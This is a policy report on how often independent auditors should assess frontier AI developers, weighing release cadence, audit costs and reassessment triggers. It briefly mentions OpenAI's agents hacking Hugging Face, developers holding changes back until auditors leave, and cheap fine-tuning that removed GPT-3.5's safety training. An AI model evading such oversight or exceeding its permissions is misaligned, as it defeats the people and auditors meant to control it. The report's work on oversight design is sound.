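The evidence for unannounced changes to filters is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update to Google's Gemini app, shipped around 26 August, made it refuse harmless creative writing and a question about document formats. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

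The complaints make a stricter filter plausible but do not establish what Google changed. The blog also cites a critical test of the filters, but that test was posted on 9 August, before the late-August update, so it cannot show what the update did. People notice a stricter filter because it blocks their requests. If Google had loosened its filter for questions about pathogens, most users would never have encountered the difference, and the few who had been trying to get past the filter would have had no reason to complain.

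### New tools and longer tasks

A developer can let a model do new things without retraining it. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and 36 days later added Computer Use, a tool that lets the model operate a browser, a phone or a desktop computer. An assessment finished at launch would not have tested the model with that tool.

Other additions reduce how often a person has to be involved. Since 10 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), customers have been able to let Anthropic's server decide whether to allow each of an agent's actions, with the option of pausing for human approval. On 9 October the company added a feature that lets an agent write a program to run many other agents in the background. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, lets OpenAI's personal agents pay for things,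 although the user still has to authorise each purchase.

Outsiders can usually see changes of this kind, because developers want customers to use the new tools. But outsiders can't see which tools and permissions a developer gives its own staff.

### Models used only inside the company

Public evidence about internal models is scarce, and most of it comes out by accident. When Anthropic explained the Claude Code problems, it mentioned that it had started adjusting the product for Opus 4.7 "a few weeks before" releasing the model on 16 April 2026. Its staff were therefore already working with Opus 4.7 in March or early April, while its public products still ran on older models.

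Some models reach selected customers first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to members of its Daybreak programme on 3 September 2026, before making it widely available. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. Outsiders knew that this model existed, but they can't query a model on a company's internal network, and the company may not mention it until launch.

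Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. For risks such as theft of the weights or sabotage of the developer's own work, the relevant date is when the company first has the model. An IVO can learn that date only from company records or staff.

### How often developers announce changes

The table counts only announced changes, over the 183 days from 14 April to 13 October 2026. It includes general-purpose text models and leaves out models made only for images, speech, video or robots. Each Claude Fable model and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos, count as one model. The last column counts announcements that a developer had retuned an existing model, put a different model behind an existing name, or changed the tools or the way of working available to existing models.

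| Developer | New models | Announced changes to existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | At least 5, including the browser tool and automatic approval of actions |
| Google | 6: Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash, 4 Argon | At least 5, including Computer Use and two redirected model names |
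| OpenAI | At least 5: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | At least 2: GPT-5.5 Instant and `chat-latest` |

Most of the dates come from the companies' own notes and announcements, including Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for Opus 4.8, OpenAI's list of its autumn launches, and OpenAI (2026) for GPT-6.1 Sol. The date for Sonnet 5 comes from Claude Marketplaces (2026), an outside site.

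Together, the three companies released at least 20 new models and made at least 12 other changes, or about one change every six days. An IVO that worked only for Anthropic would have had at least 14 of these changes to consider, or about one every 13 days. If it had finished an assessment of Fable 5 at launch on 9 June, its next report would not have been due until 9 December under the FRONTIER Act's six-month limit. By then Anthropic had replaced its leading model twice, with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

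Reading the release notes takes some work. Anthropic's developer release notes have entries on at least 48 of the 125 days from 8 July to 9 November, and most concern prices, account management and software development kits. OpenAI spreads its announcements over several pages. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in May but omit the launch of GPT-5.5 itself, and Releasebot's copy of those notes has no entries between 18 August and 14 October, a period that includes the launch of GPT-6 Astra. An IVO that relied on that page alone could have missed OpenAI's most important release of the year.

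### How much capability changes in six months

A count treats a small revision and a major new model alike, so an IVO also needs to know how much abilities change. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Smol AI gives a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. Five months after that model's launch, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, so different test settings may explain part of the gap.

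The change was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), leading models scored under 1%. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%, according to 9to5Mac. A finding in March that models could not do this kind of task would have been out of date by the next six-monthly report.

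The software around the model accounts for some of that score. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

An IVO that tracks only a general score can also miss a change in the ability that matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol eight weeks earlier (Willison, 2026). But OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes each. Sol had completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. OpenAI also gave Astra to selected customers first because of its cybersecurity abilities.

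### Changes that nobody announces

Nobody outside the companies knows how often they make unannounced changes. The documented cases became known mostly because users disliked the result and complained until the company investigated. This makes them a poor sample of the changes an IVO worries about most. If an update made a model slightly better at planning a cyberattack, ordinary users would have little reason to notice. The o4-mini case is more encouraging because OpenAI caught a worrying change within a week through its own monitoring. An IVO would need access to that monitoring to benefit from it.

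Most of the documented problems were also brief. Grok's July episode lasted 16 hours, and the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. At least one of the three Claude Code problems was present on about 42 days in March and April 2026. A one-day check at a random point in a six-month interval would have had a 23% chance of falling on one of those days and about a 1% chance of overlapping with the Grok episode. Auditors would also have needed a test that could detect the problem, and the developers often lacked one.

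Almost all of these cases were faults or misjudgements, and the companies had good commercial reasons to fix them. Someone deliberately evaded xAI's review in May 2025, but nothing suggests they meant to mislead an auditor. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it wanted to hide a change, for example by giving the IVO's accounts an approved version while everyone else used another. OpenAI's October update to GPT-6 shows that this would take only ordinary technical means, since the company already serves different versions to different groups of customers.

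## How to choose the interval between audits

The best interval depends on how quickly findings go out of date, what an audit costs, and how much harm a change could do before anyone examines it. A simple formula gives a reasonable estimate of how quickly findings go out of date, and rough estimates exist for the cost of an audit. The harm is much harder to estimate, and the best interval could be anything from a few weeks to well over a year, depending on how large the harm is.

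### How quickly findings go out of date

Call a change material if the last finding may no longer hold after it. Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per month. The chance that none has arrived by t months after an audit is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. With an audit every T months, averaging that chance over the interval gives the share of time for which the last finding still describes the system:

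(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* for search engines, which must decide how often to revisit the web pages they have copied. They tested the assumption that pages change at random on 270 websites over more than four months, and it described real pages well.

For a frontier developer, r is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic announced at least 14 changes in the six months to mid-October 2026. If about one in five was material, material changes came about once every two months, so r is 0.5 per month, the rate used in the table.

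| Audit interval | Share of time the finding is current, if the audit is instant | The same, if the audit takes a month | Average time from a change to a report that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 79% | 48% | 1.5 months |
| Quarterly | 52% | 31% | 2.5 months |
| Six-monthly | 32% | 19% | 4 months |
| Annual | 17% | 10% | 7 months |

On average, a change occurs half an interval before the next audit begins, and the last column adds the month that the audit takes. If auditors describe the system as it stood on their first day, their report is already a month old when it appears, which multiplies the share by e^(−r), or 0.61. With monthly audits, shortening each audit from a month to two weeks would raise the share from 48% to 61%.

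These figures are sensitive to r. If all 14 of Anthropic's changes had been material, the findings of six-monthly audits would have been current only 7% of the time, even if each audit had taken no time.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a recent study of bias, provides a small independent check on the rate. Facchini asked language models from five providers how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini tested six models on 14 September 2026 and again 34 days later. Three showed no reliable change. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured graduates of elite universities more strongly than before, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol was unclear, and Google had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with a newer model. Counting the replacement, there were two clear changes among six models in 34 days, or about one per model every three months, which is a little slower than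 the rate in the table. Six models with one repeat each provide little evidence, and a change in bias is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but the assumed rate does not look absurd.

In the same study, some conclusions stayed accurate for longer than others. Every model favoured elite graduates in all 16 of the main test runs, but the size of the preference changed. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite graduates about €17,000 more than other founders. That figure was out of date a year later, when the difference under the same model name was about €13,000.

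An IVO can consider how wide a margin a system's safeguards passed by when it sets the date for the next audit. If the margin was wide, most changes will not alter the audit's conclusion, so r is low. A system that barely passed needs another audit sooner, even if its developer releases the same number of updates.

### When changes do not arrive at random

Developers plan their releases, so the random-arrival assumption is only a starting point. If a developer shipped material changes three at a time, on unpredictable dates about twice a year, a finding from a six-monthly audit would be current 63% of the time rather than 32%, because three changes shipped together make a finding out of date no sooner than one would. If the developer instead shipped one change exactly every two months, and audits fell at random points in that cycle, a finding would stay current for a month on average, or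 17% of the interval between audits. Li, Cline and Loguinov extend the mathematics to patterns like these in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*.

A developer that knows the audit date can also hold a change back until the auditors have left. The finding is then wrong for almost the whole interval, however short the interval is. Surprise dates prevent this and only modestly reduce the share of time that a finding is current. If an IVO audited at completely random times, six months apart on average, that share would be 25% by Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random visits, compared with 32% for fixed dates, because some of the gaps would be very long. Picking one random day in each half-year would give 30%.

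Two visits could then be almost a year apart, which would break the six-month limit in the FRONTIER Act. Visiting on one random day in each quarter would keep every gap below six months.

The formula also treats a change as permanent, but Grok's worst episode in July 2025 lasted 16 hours, after which an earlier finding could have become accurate again. A finding can also stop being accurate when the developer has changed nothing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's reports. In August 2025 the company described cyberattacks in which humans were still closely directing its model. By November it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An assessment that assumed attackers like those in the August report would have needed revision within three months.

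### What an audit costs and who can do it

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on trusting what the company says.

| Level | Duration | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
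| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Careless safety work; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Ongoing, over several years | Most concealment; changes that invalidate a finding | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

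Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, both only with investment. They thought AAL-4 might follow in late 2027.

Deeper audits take longer, so their findings are more likely to be out of date. An IVO could repeat an AAL-1 audit every couple of months, but it would rely heavily on the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditors confirm that they are testing the same system that the public uses, which is a large improvement, but the work takes months. If it takes three months and there is one material change every two months, an AAL-2 report issued every six months would be current only 7% of the time unless the auditors kept updating it while they worked. Brundage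 and colleagues include some continuous monitoring at this level, which seems essential given this estimate.

An investigation in August 2026 provides a figure for one part of the cost. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three of the researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read closely in that time, so the researchers used AI models to help. They used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026).

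That is as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost, and it covers only the computing for a single incident. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI provided the credits for free and that the investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers. An IVO that audits on a regular schedule should have a computing budget that the developer cannot withdraw. Otherwise, the developer could slow an audit by providing fewer credits.

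Audit fees are small for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and two $1 million audits a year would add less than 0.1% to that. Skilled people are harder to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents can be no more useful than none, so auditors also need access to the company's staff.

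If six developers each needed two AAL-2 audits a year, and each audit took three months, the work would occupy three teams full time. Quarterly audits would need six teams, and monthly audits 18. Governments would also need staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, though they call this a rough first approximation. California's SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to certify its IVOs, so a law requiring monthly audits in 2027 would probably produce superficial ones.

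### Balancing the cost against the harm

A second formula uses the cost of an audit to find the best interval. Let C be the cost of one audit and h the expected loss per month from one unexamined material change. Audits every T months cost C/T a month. Changes arrive at rate r and each waits T/2 months on average, so unexamined changes cost rhT/2 a month. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens when:

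T = √(2C / (rh))

This leaves out the time the audit takes. It also assumes that the audit finds every harmful change and that the developer fixes each one immediately, and both assumptions make the audit look more effective than it is.

In this example, C is $1 million and r is 0.5. The FRONTIER Act counts damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, so h is $1 billion multiplied by the chance that one unexamined change causes a loss of that size in a given month.

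| Monthly chance of a $1 billion loss from one unexamined change | h | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | 6.3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 2 months |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | 19 days |

On these assumptions, a six-month interval is right if each unexamined change has about a one in 9,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each month, but nobody knows whether it does. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that the chance is no higher would take about 27,000 months of unexamined changes without a catastrophe. Six developers audited every six months, each with one or two unexamined changes at any time, would take about 250 years to accumulate that experience. The estimate therefore has to come from expert judgement, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than the table's factor of a thousand.

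The formula is still useful. Because of the square root, an estimate of h that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the interval by only a factor of 10. If a developer wants annual audits, an official can also use the formula to calculate the risk estimate that interval implies and ask whether the developer would defend it. With the same C and r, annual audits are right only if the monthly chance is about one in 36,000.

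The formula also helps explain why developers should not choose the interval themselves. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe would use a tenth of the true h, so its preferred interval would be about three times too long. For example, it would want an audit about every six months when the public would want one every two.

The formula is least useful for harm that happens quickly. It spreads the expected loss evenly over the months before the next audit, but a new ability to attack computer networks might cause its damage in the first week. Even a monthly audit would usually come too late for changes like that, so the developer has to examine them before release.

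### How other industries set intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. It estimates about 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. It has accepted longer intervals for some material in countries that give it wider access.

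The same reasoning works for some AI risks. If a loosened filter helps someone make a pathogen, that person may still need weeks or months of laboratory work, so a monthly check has some chance of finding the problem in time. An agent that can break into computer systems may need only hours to do harm. Nuclear inspectors can weigh, count and seal nuclear material, but an IVO has no comparable way to measure dangerous knowledge inside a model.

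The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two, and the commission rotates them after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the operator. They mainly watch how people run a plant whose design changes slowly. A resident inspector at an AI company would have to spend much more time keeping up with changes to the product.

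American law requires regulators to examine most banks on site at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Dedicated teams also supervise the largest banks all year round. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Similarly, an IVO that hears of every change will do little good if it takes months to object to one.

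The private bodies that certify medical devices in Europe are probably the closest match to an IVO, since manufacturers choose and pay them. EU rules require them to audit each manufacturer at least once a year and to visit unannounced at least once every five years. Regulators began requiring surprise visits after PIP, a French company, was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when its auditors were coming and hid the evidence. AI developers can swap a model or a filter far more easily than PIP could move barrels of silicone, so one surprise visit every five years would be much too few.

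Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and find that government bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive, as in aviation safety and nuclear plant cybersecurity. Who does the auditing also matters for the interval, because a government inspector who comes back early does not risk losing a client.

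### Different intervals for different parts

Auditing everything in a company at the same interval wastes effort. Gomez and colleagues write about internal audit, in which a company's own auditors report to its board, but most of their reasoning also applies to an IVO. They expect tests of a model to go out of date fastest, because both models and methods of attack keep changing. Logging, access controls and similar systems change more slowly, and the rules about who can approve a release change even more slowly. Unfortunately, model tests also cost the most and delay releases the most.

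They discuss four rhythms for this work:

- Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas and suit governance and stable controls.
- Quarterly or six-monthly audits suit the riskiest areas, or the period after a serious incident. They are rare even in other high-risk industries because each one takes weeks of work on both sides.
- Ad hoc reviews answer a narrow question within six to eight weeks, with less certainty than a full audit.
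- Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. It disturbs staff least but requires a large investment at the start, and someone has to check the software.

Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, examining training runs and releases as they happen, and relying on automated monitoring for settings that change from day to day.

Cho and Garcia-Molina's mathematics supports that last step by showing that what changes most often should not always be checked most often. Suppose an IVO audits two parts of a company twice a year each, and one part changes about once a year while the other changes weekly. Two extra audits a year of the slow part would raise the share of time that its finding is current from 79% to 88%, while two extra audits of the fast part would raise that share from 4% to 8%. If the fast part is dangerous, it needs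 monitoring by software, since no affordable number of audits will keep up with it.

### Calendar, triggers, discretion or continuous presence

The main advantage of auditing on a fixed schedule is that it does not depend on anyone noticing or admitting a change. It catches slow drift, both sides can plan for it, and a developer cannot argue that too little has changed to justify an audit. However, it wastes effort when little has changed, and it can leave large changes unexamined until the next scheduled audit.

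Triggers are events or measured thresholds that require an assessment before the next scheduled one. They concentrate audit effort on the times when the model changes, and Facchini argues for tying new audits to model changes instead of a fixed interval. Suppose the developer reports four out of five material changes and the IVO examines each of them promptly. An unreported change then occurs only once every ten months on average, and the findings of six-monthly audits are current 75% of the time (ignoring the time the reviews take), compared with 32% with scheduled audits alone. That nearly matches monthly audits, with about seven reviews a year instead of twelve.

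But a trigger works only if someone reports the change. Facchini read the public terms of five model providers and one hosting platform, and found no contract that promised to announce changes or keep a model stable. Triggers are therefore more useful to an IVO when its client is honest than when the client has something to hide.

Thresholds are also easy to write badly. The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, calls for an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, whichever comes first. Combining a date with a trigger is sensible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the rule a high score but notes that it could define "performance" more fully. If performance means a test score out of 100, for example, a model that already scores 20 can never improve sixfold.

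A trigger can also be too sensitive. If each of Anthropic's 14 announced changes had led to an AAL-1 audit, the audits would have cost at least $4.2 million over six months, and a new one lasting several weeks would have started every 13 days. Most triggered reviews have to be much narrower and examine only what the change could have affected.

The FRONTIER Act lets the auditor choose the interval, up to a limit of six months. The argument for this discretion is that the auditor knows things a legislator cannot. The IVO has seen how narrowly the safeguards passed and may know that a stronger model will finish training next month, so it is best placed to estimate r, and perhaps h. But it also wants to keep the developer as a client, which may lead it to choose longer intervals. A regulator could require every report to give the date of the next audit and the reasons for it, then compare the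 answers across IVOs. This would at least show whether an IVO always chose the maximum, and what reasons it gave.

Auditors who are continuously present can see a change while the company is still planning it, and can notice a temporary change that would be gone before a scheduled visit. The wait before auditors can see a change, which averages half the interval between scheduled audits, almost disappears. AAL-3 is meant to provide this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies in September 2026. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". It would help to rotate the evaluators, as is done at reactors, and to keep scheduled audits, because people who watch a system change a little every day may never ask whether they would still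 approve the system as a whole.

### The objection from industry

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, criticized the June 2026 draft of the federal bill for its "aggressive auditing regime". Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, said the audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that going without IVOs would be riskier than relying on them, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports.

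Neither statement settles how often audits should happen. The July bill would affect few entrepreneurs, because it requires an IVO only for the very largest developers. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but the risk depends more on how many people have access, and on what terms, than on how many reports they write. Sending a new team every quarter would expose more than keeping one small team that works on the company's premises and equipment. Steinhauser's reply assumes a large h without justification.

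Gomez and colleagues describe a more serious burden. Every extra audit means more interviews, document requests and follow-up for the engineers and safety staff who are supposed to be reducing the risk. If audits take up the time of the people who maintain the filters, auditing more often could make the system less safe. This is a good argument against monthly full audits, but a weaker one against frequent checks that collect evidence automatically or reviews that cover only what has changed since the previous audit.

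A reasonable schedule for a very large developer would be a full assessment every six months, a governance review every year, and a short review whenever the developer reports a material change. On a random day each month, the IVO would also run a cheap check of whether the system still matches the one it assessed. In the earlier example, the developer reports four out of five changes. Monthly checks that reliably caught the unreported one would raise the share of time that the finding is current from 75% to roughly 95%. Doubling the number of full assessments would raise that share only to 86% and, at $1 million per assessment, would cost another $2 million a year.

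## Which changes should require a new assessment

An IVO cannot repeat its assessment every time a developer edits a prompt, so someone has to decide which changes require a new one. Under Section 3(d) of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set criteria for a "substantial modification". The June draft allowed the Secretary of Commerce to write such criteria but did not require it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

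### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a substantial modification

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines the term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. The discussion draft that two House members published in June has the same definition.

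The definition is partly circular. It counts a change as substantial only if the change needs an assessment, but officials would consult the definition to find out whether a change needs one. The criteria will therefore have to specify which changes do.

It also covers only deployment, which the bill defines as making a model available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. California's SB 53 uses broader wording, requiring a transparency report when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 bases the requirement on changes to the model rather than to its deployment.

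The difference matters when a developer retrains a model and serves the new weights under the old name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If the customers, tools and settings stay the same, the deployment has not changed, and the federal definition probably does not apply. The bill may still cover this case, for two reasons. It also requires a transparency report for a "new" model, a term it does not define. And its definition of a frontier model mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that further training is one kind of substantial modification.

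A developer's lawyers would point to section 8, under which an emergency order against a model also applies to versions made by modifying its weights through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or several other listed methods. They could argue that Congress knew how to cover changed weights and chose not to in the definition.

A weakened safeguard fits the definition better, because filters are part of how a developer deploys a model. But the bill's examples all add something, so the criteria should state that removing or loosening a safeguard also counts. A second rule in the bill may also apply. A large developer that significantly changes how it mitigates catastrophic risk under its safety framework has made a "material modification" to the framework and must publish a justification within 30 days after the change, but the rule does not require a new assessment.

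A company that uses a new, stronger model internally for its own research has not deployed it under the bill's definition. The IVO's assessments and the developer's quarterly risk summaries cover internal use, but a stronger model does not make either due sooner.

The Under Secretary can use the section 3(d) criteria to settle doubtful cases within the definition, but extending the definition to cover internal models would invite a lawsuit. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, although they respect powers that a law clearly delegates.

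Other parts of the bill provide a safer legal basis. Section 3(c) directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, which could include a review whenever a developer retrains a public model or starts using a stronger one internally. Section 3(b) covers developers' own frameworks, which must describe how each company decides whether a modification is substantial. Rules under all three subsections are due within 180 days, and the first frameworks are not due until a year after enactment, so developers could build the criteria into them from the start.

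Congress could close most of the gap by adding a few words to the definition so that it covers a significant change "to such model, or in how it is deployed or used internally". It should also correct the cross-reference in section 3(d), which cites "subsection (t)" of a section whose definitions are numbered rather than lettered.

### Six possible triggers

The table compares six candidate triggers for an early assessment.

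| Trigger | What someone measures | Who can measure it | What it misses | When it fires needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added training compute | Operations spent on further training since the last full assessment | The developer, and an IVO with access to training records | Cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals; new tools; looser filters | Long training on harmless material, such as more languages |
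| Capability gain | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | The developer and the IVO; outsiders only with the public filters in place | Skills that nobody tests; gains on tests where the model already scores near the top | Chance variation; better test software |
| Changed safeguards | The share of harmful test requests that get through | The developer and the IVO; outsiders in part | New attacks that defeat an unchanged filter | Edits that only stop the filter from blocking harmless requests |
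| New tools or access | Tools, permissions and groups of customers | Anyone, for public features; the developer and the IVO for the rest | Tools that customers build themselves | Minor features, such as support for another file format |
| Wider internal use | Who uses the model, with what permissions, and how much it does without review | The developer, and an IVO with access to internal logs | A small team with powerful permissions | Chat access for more staff to a model the IVO has already assessed |
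| Incidents | Thefts, misuse, loss of control and failed safeguards | The developer, users, victims and researchers | Harm that nobody has noticed or traced to the model | Incidents with a cause outside the system |

Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got around the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A compute trigger would never fire on a change that small. It is still useful as a backstop, because a developer that has used a lot of compute on further training has probably changed something.

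A capability trigger is more direct, but the test has to be large enough to avoid frequent false alarms. If a model can answer half the questions of a certain kind, and an IVO gives it 200 new ones at each retest, the difference between two scores has a standard error of five percentage points, so an unchanged model will appear to gain at least five points about one time in six. If a gain of that size triggers a new assessment and the IVO runs ten such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than four in five. With 2,000 questions per test, the chance of a false alarm on any one test falls below one in a thousand.

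For safeguards, the criteria should set a limit on the share of dangerous requests that get through. A filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests lets through twice as many as one that blocks 99%, even though the two block rates look similar.

A new tool should require a new assessment if it lets the model take an action it could previously only describe, or if it gives more people access to a version with fewer restrictions. Most features in a developer's release notes would not meet this test. For internal use, permissions matter more than the number of users. For example, fifty agents that can change the company's training code without review are a greater concern than 5,000 employees who use the model to draft emails.

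An assessment triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent the first harm, but this trigger depends least on the developer, since a victim or an outside researcher can report an incident. The criteria should include failed safeguards that have caused no known harm, which the bill's definition of a critical safety incident mostly leaves out. Section 5(h) allows this because it lets the Under Secretary order an assessment after any significant change in risk.

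### The triggers developers use now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies METR studied for its first edition, in 2024, used capability thresholds. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

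Such thresholds are far apart. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models only High. A model could improve a great deal without leaving the High range, so an IVO also needs a trigger that compares each model with the last one it assessed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July makes comparisons of this kind. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Its Risk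 Reports always cover models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic treats weaker safeguards less urgently. It promises either to keep to the safeguards in its last Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A loosened filter could therefore go unreported for up to six months. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would go further. It would require a new system card, a public document on a model's abilities and risks, when a developer releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The rule applies at deployment, so it may not cover a filter that the developer loosens months later.

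For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists much the same triggers as the EU Code, including further training, riskier uses and serious incidents. OpenAI may also run quick evaluations when it releases an updated model, but it does not promise to.

Under the same framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail. An IVO could require such a list from every developer, add its own conditions, and review the system if any of them occurred. For example, if a conclusion depends on human reviewers checking flagged conversations, replacing the reviewers would trigger a review even if no general rule covered that change.

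Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. This rule was in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 until February 2026. The policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better ways of using the model. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much they added.

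The first version of the policy, from 2023, set a time limit of three months. Anthropic (2026) says it later chose six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also reports a problem with fixed thresholds: by February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could automate a junior researcher's work, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted.

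### Three existing designs

#### The EU's compute test

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

The EU's limit is very high for a safety trigger. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁶ operations, the EU's limit would be more than 500,000 times the compute used for that fine-tuning.

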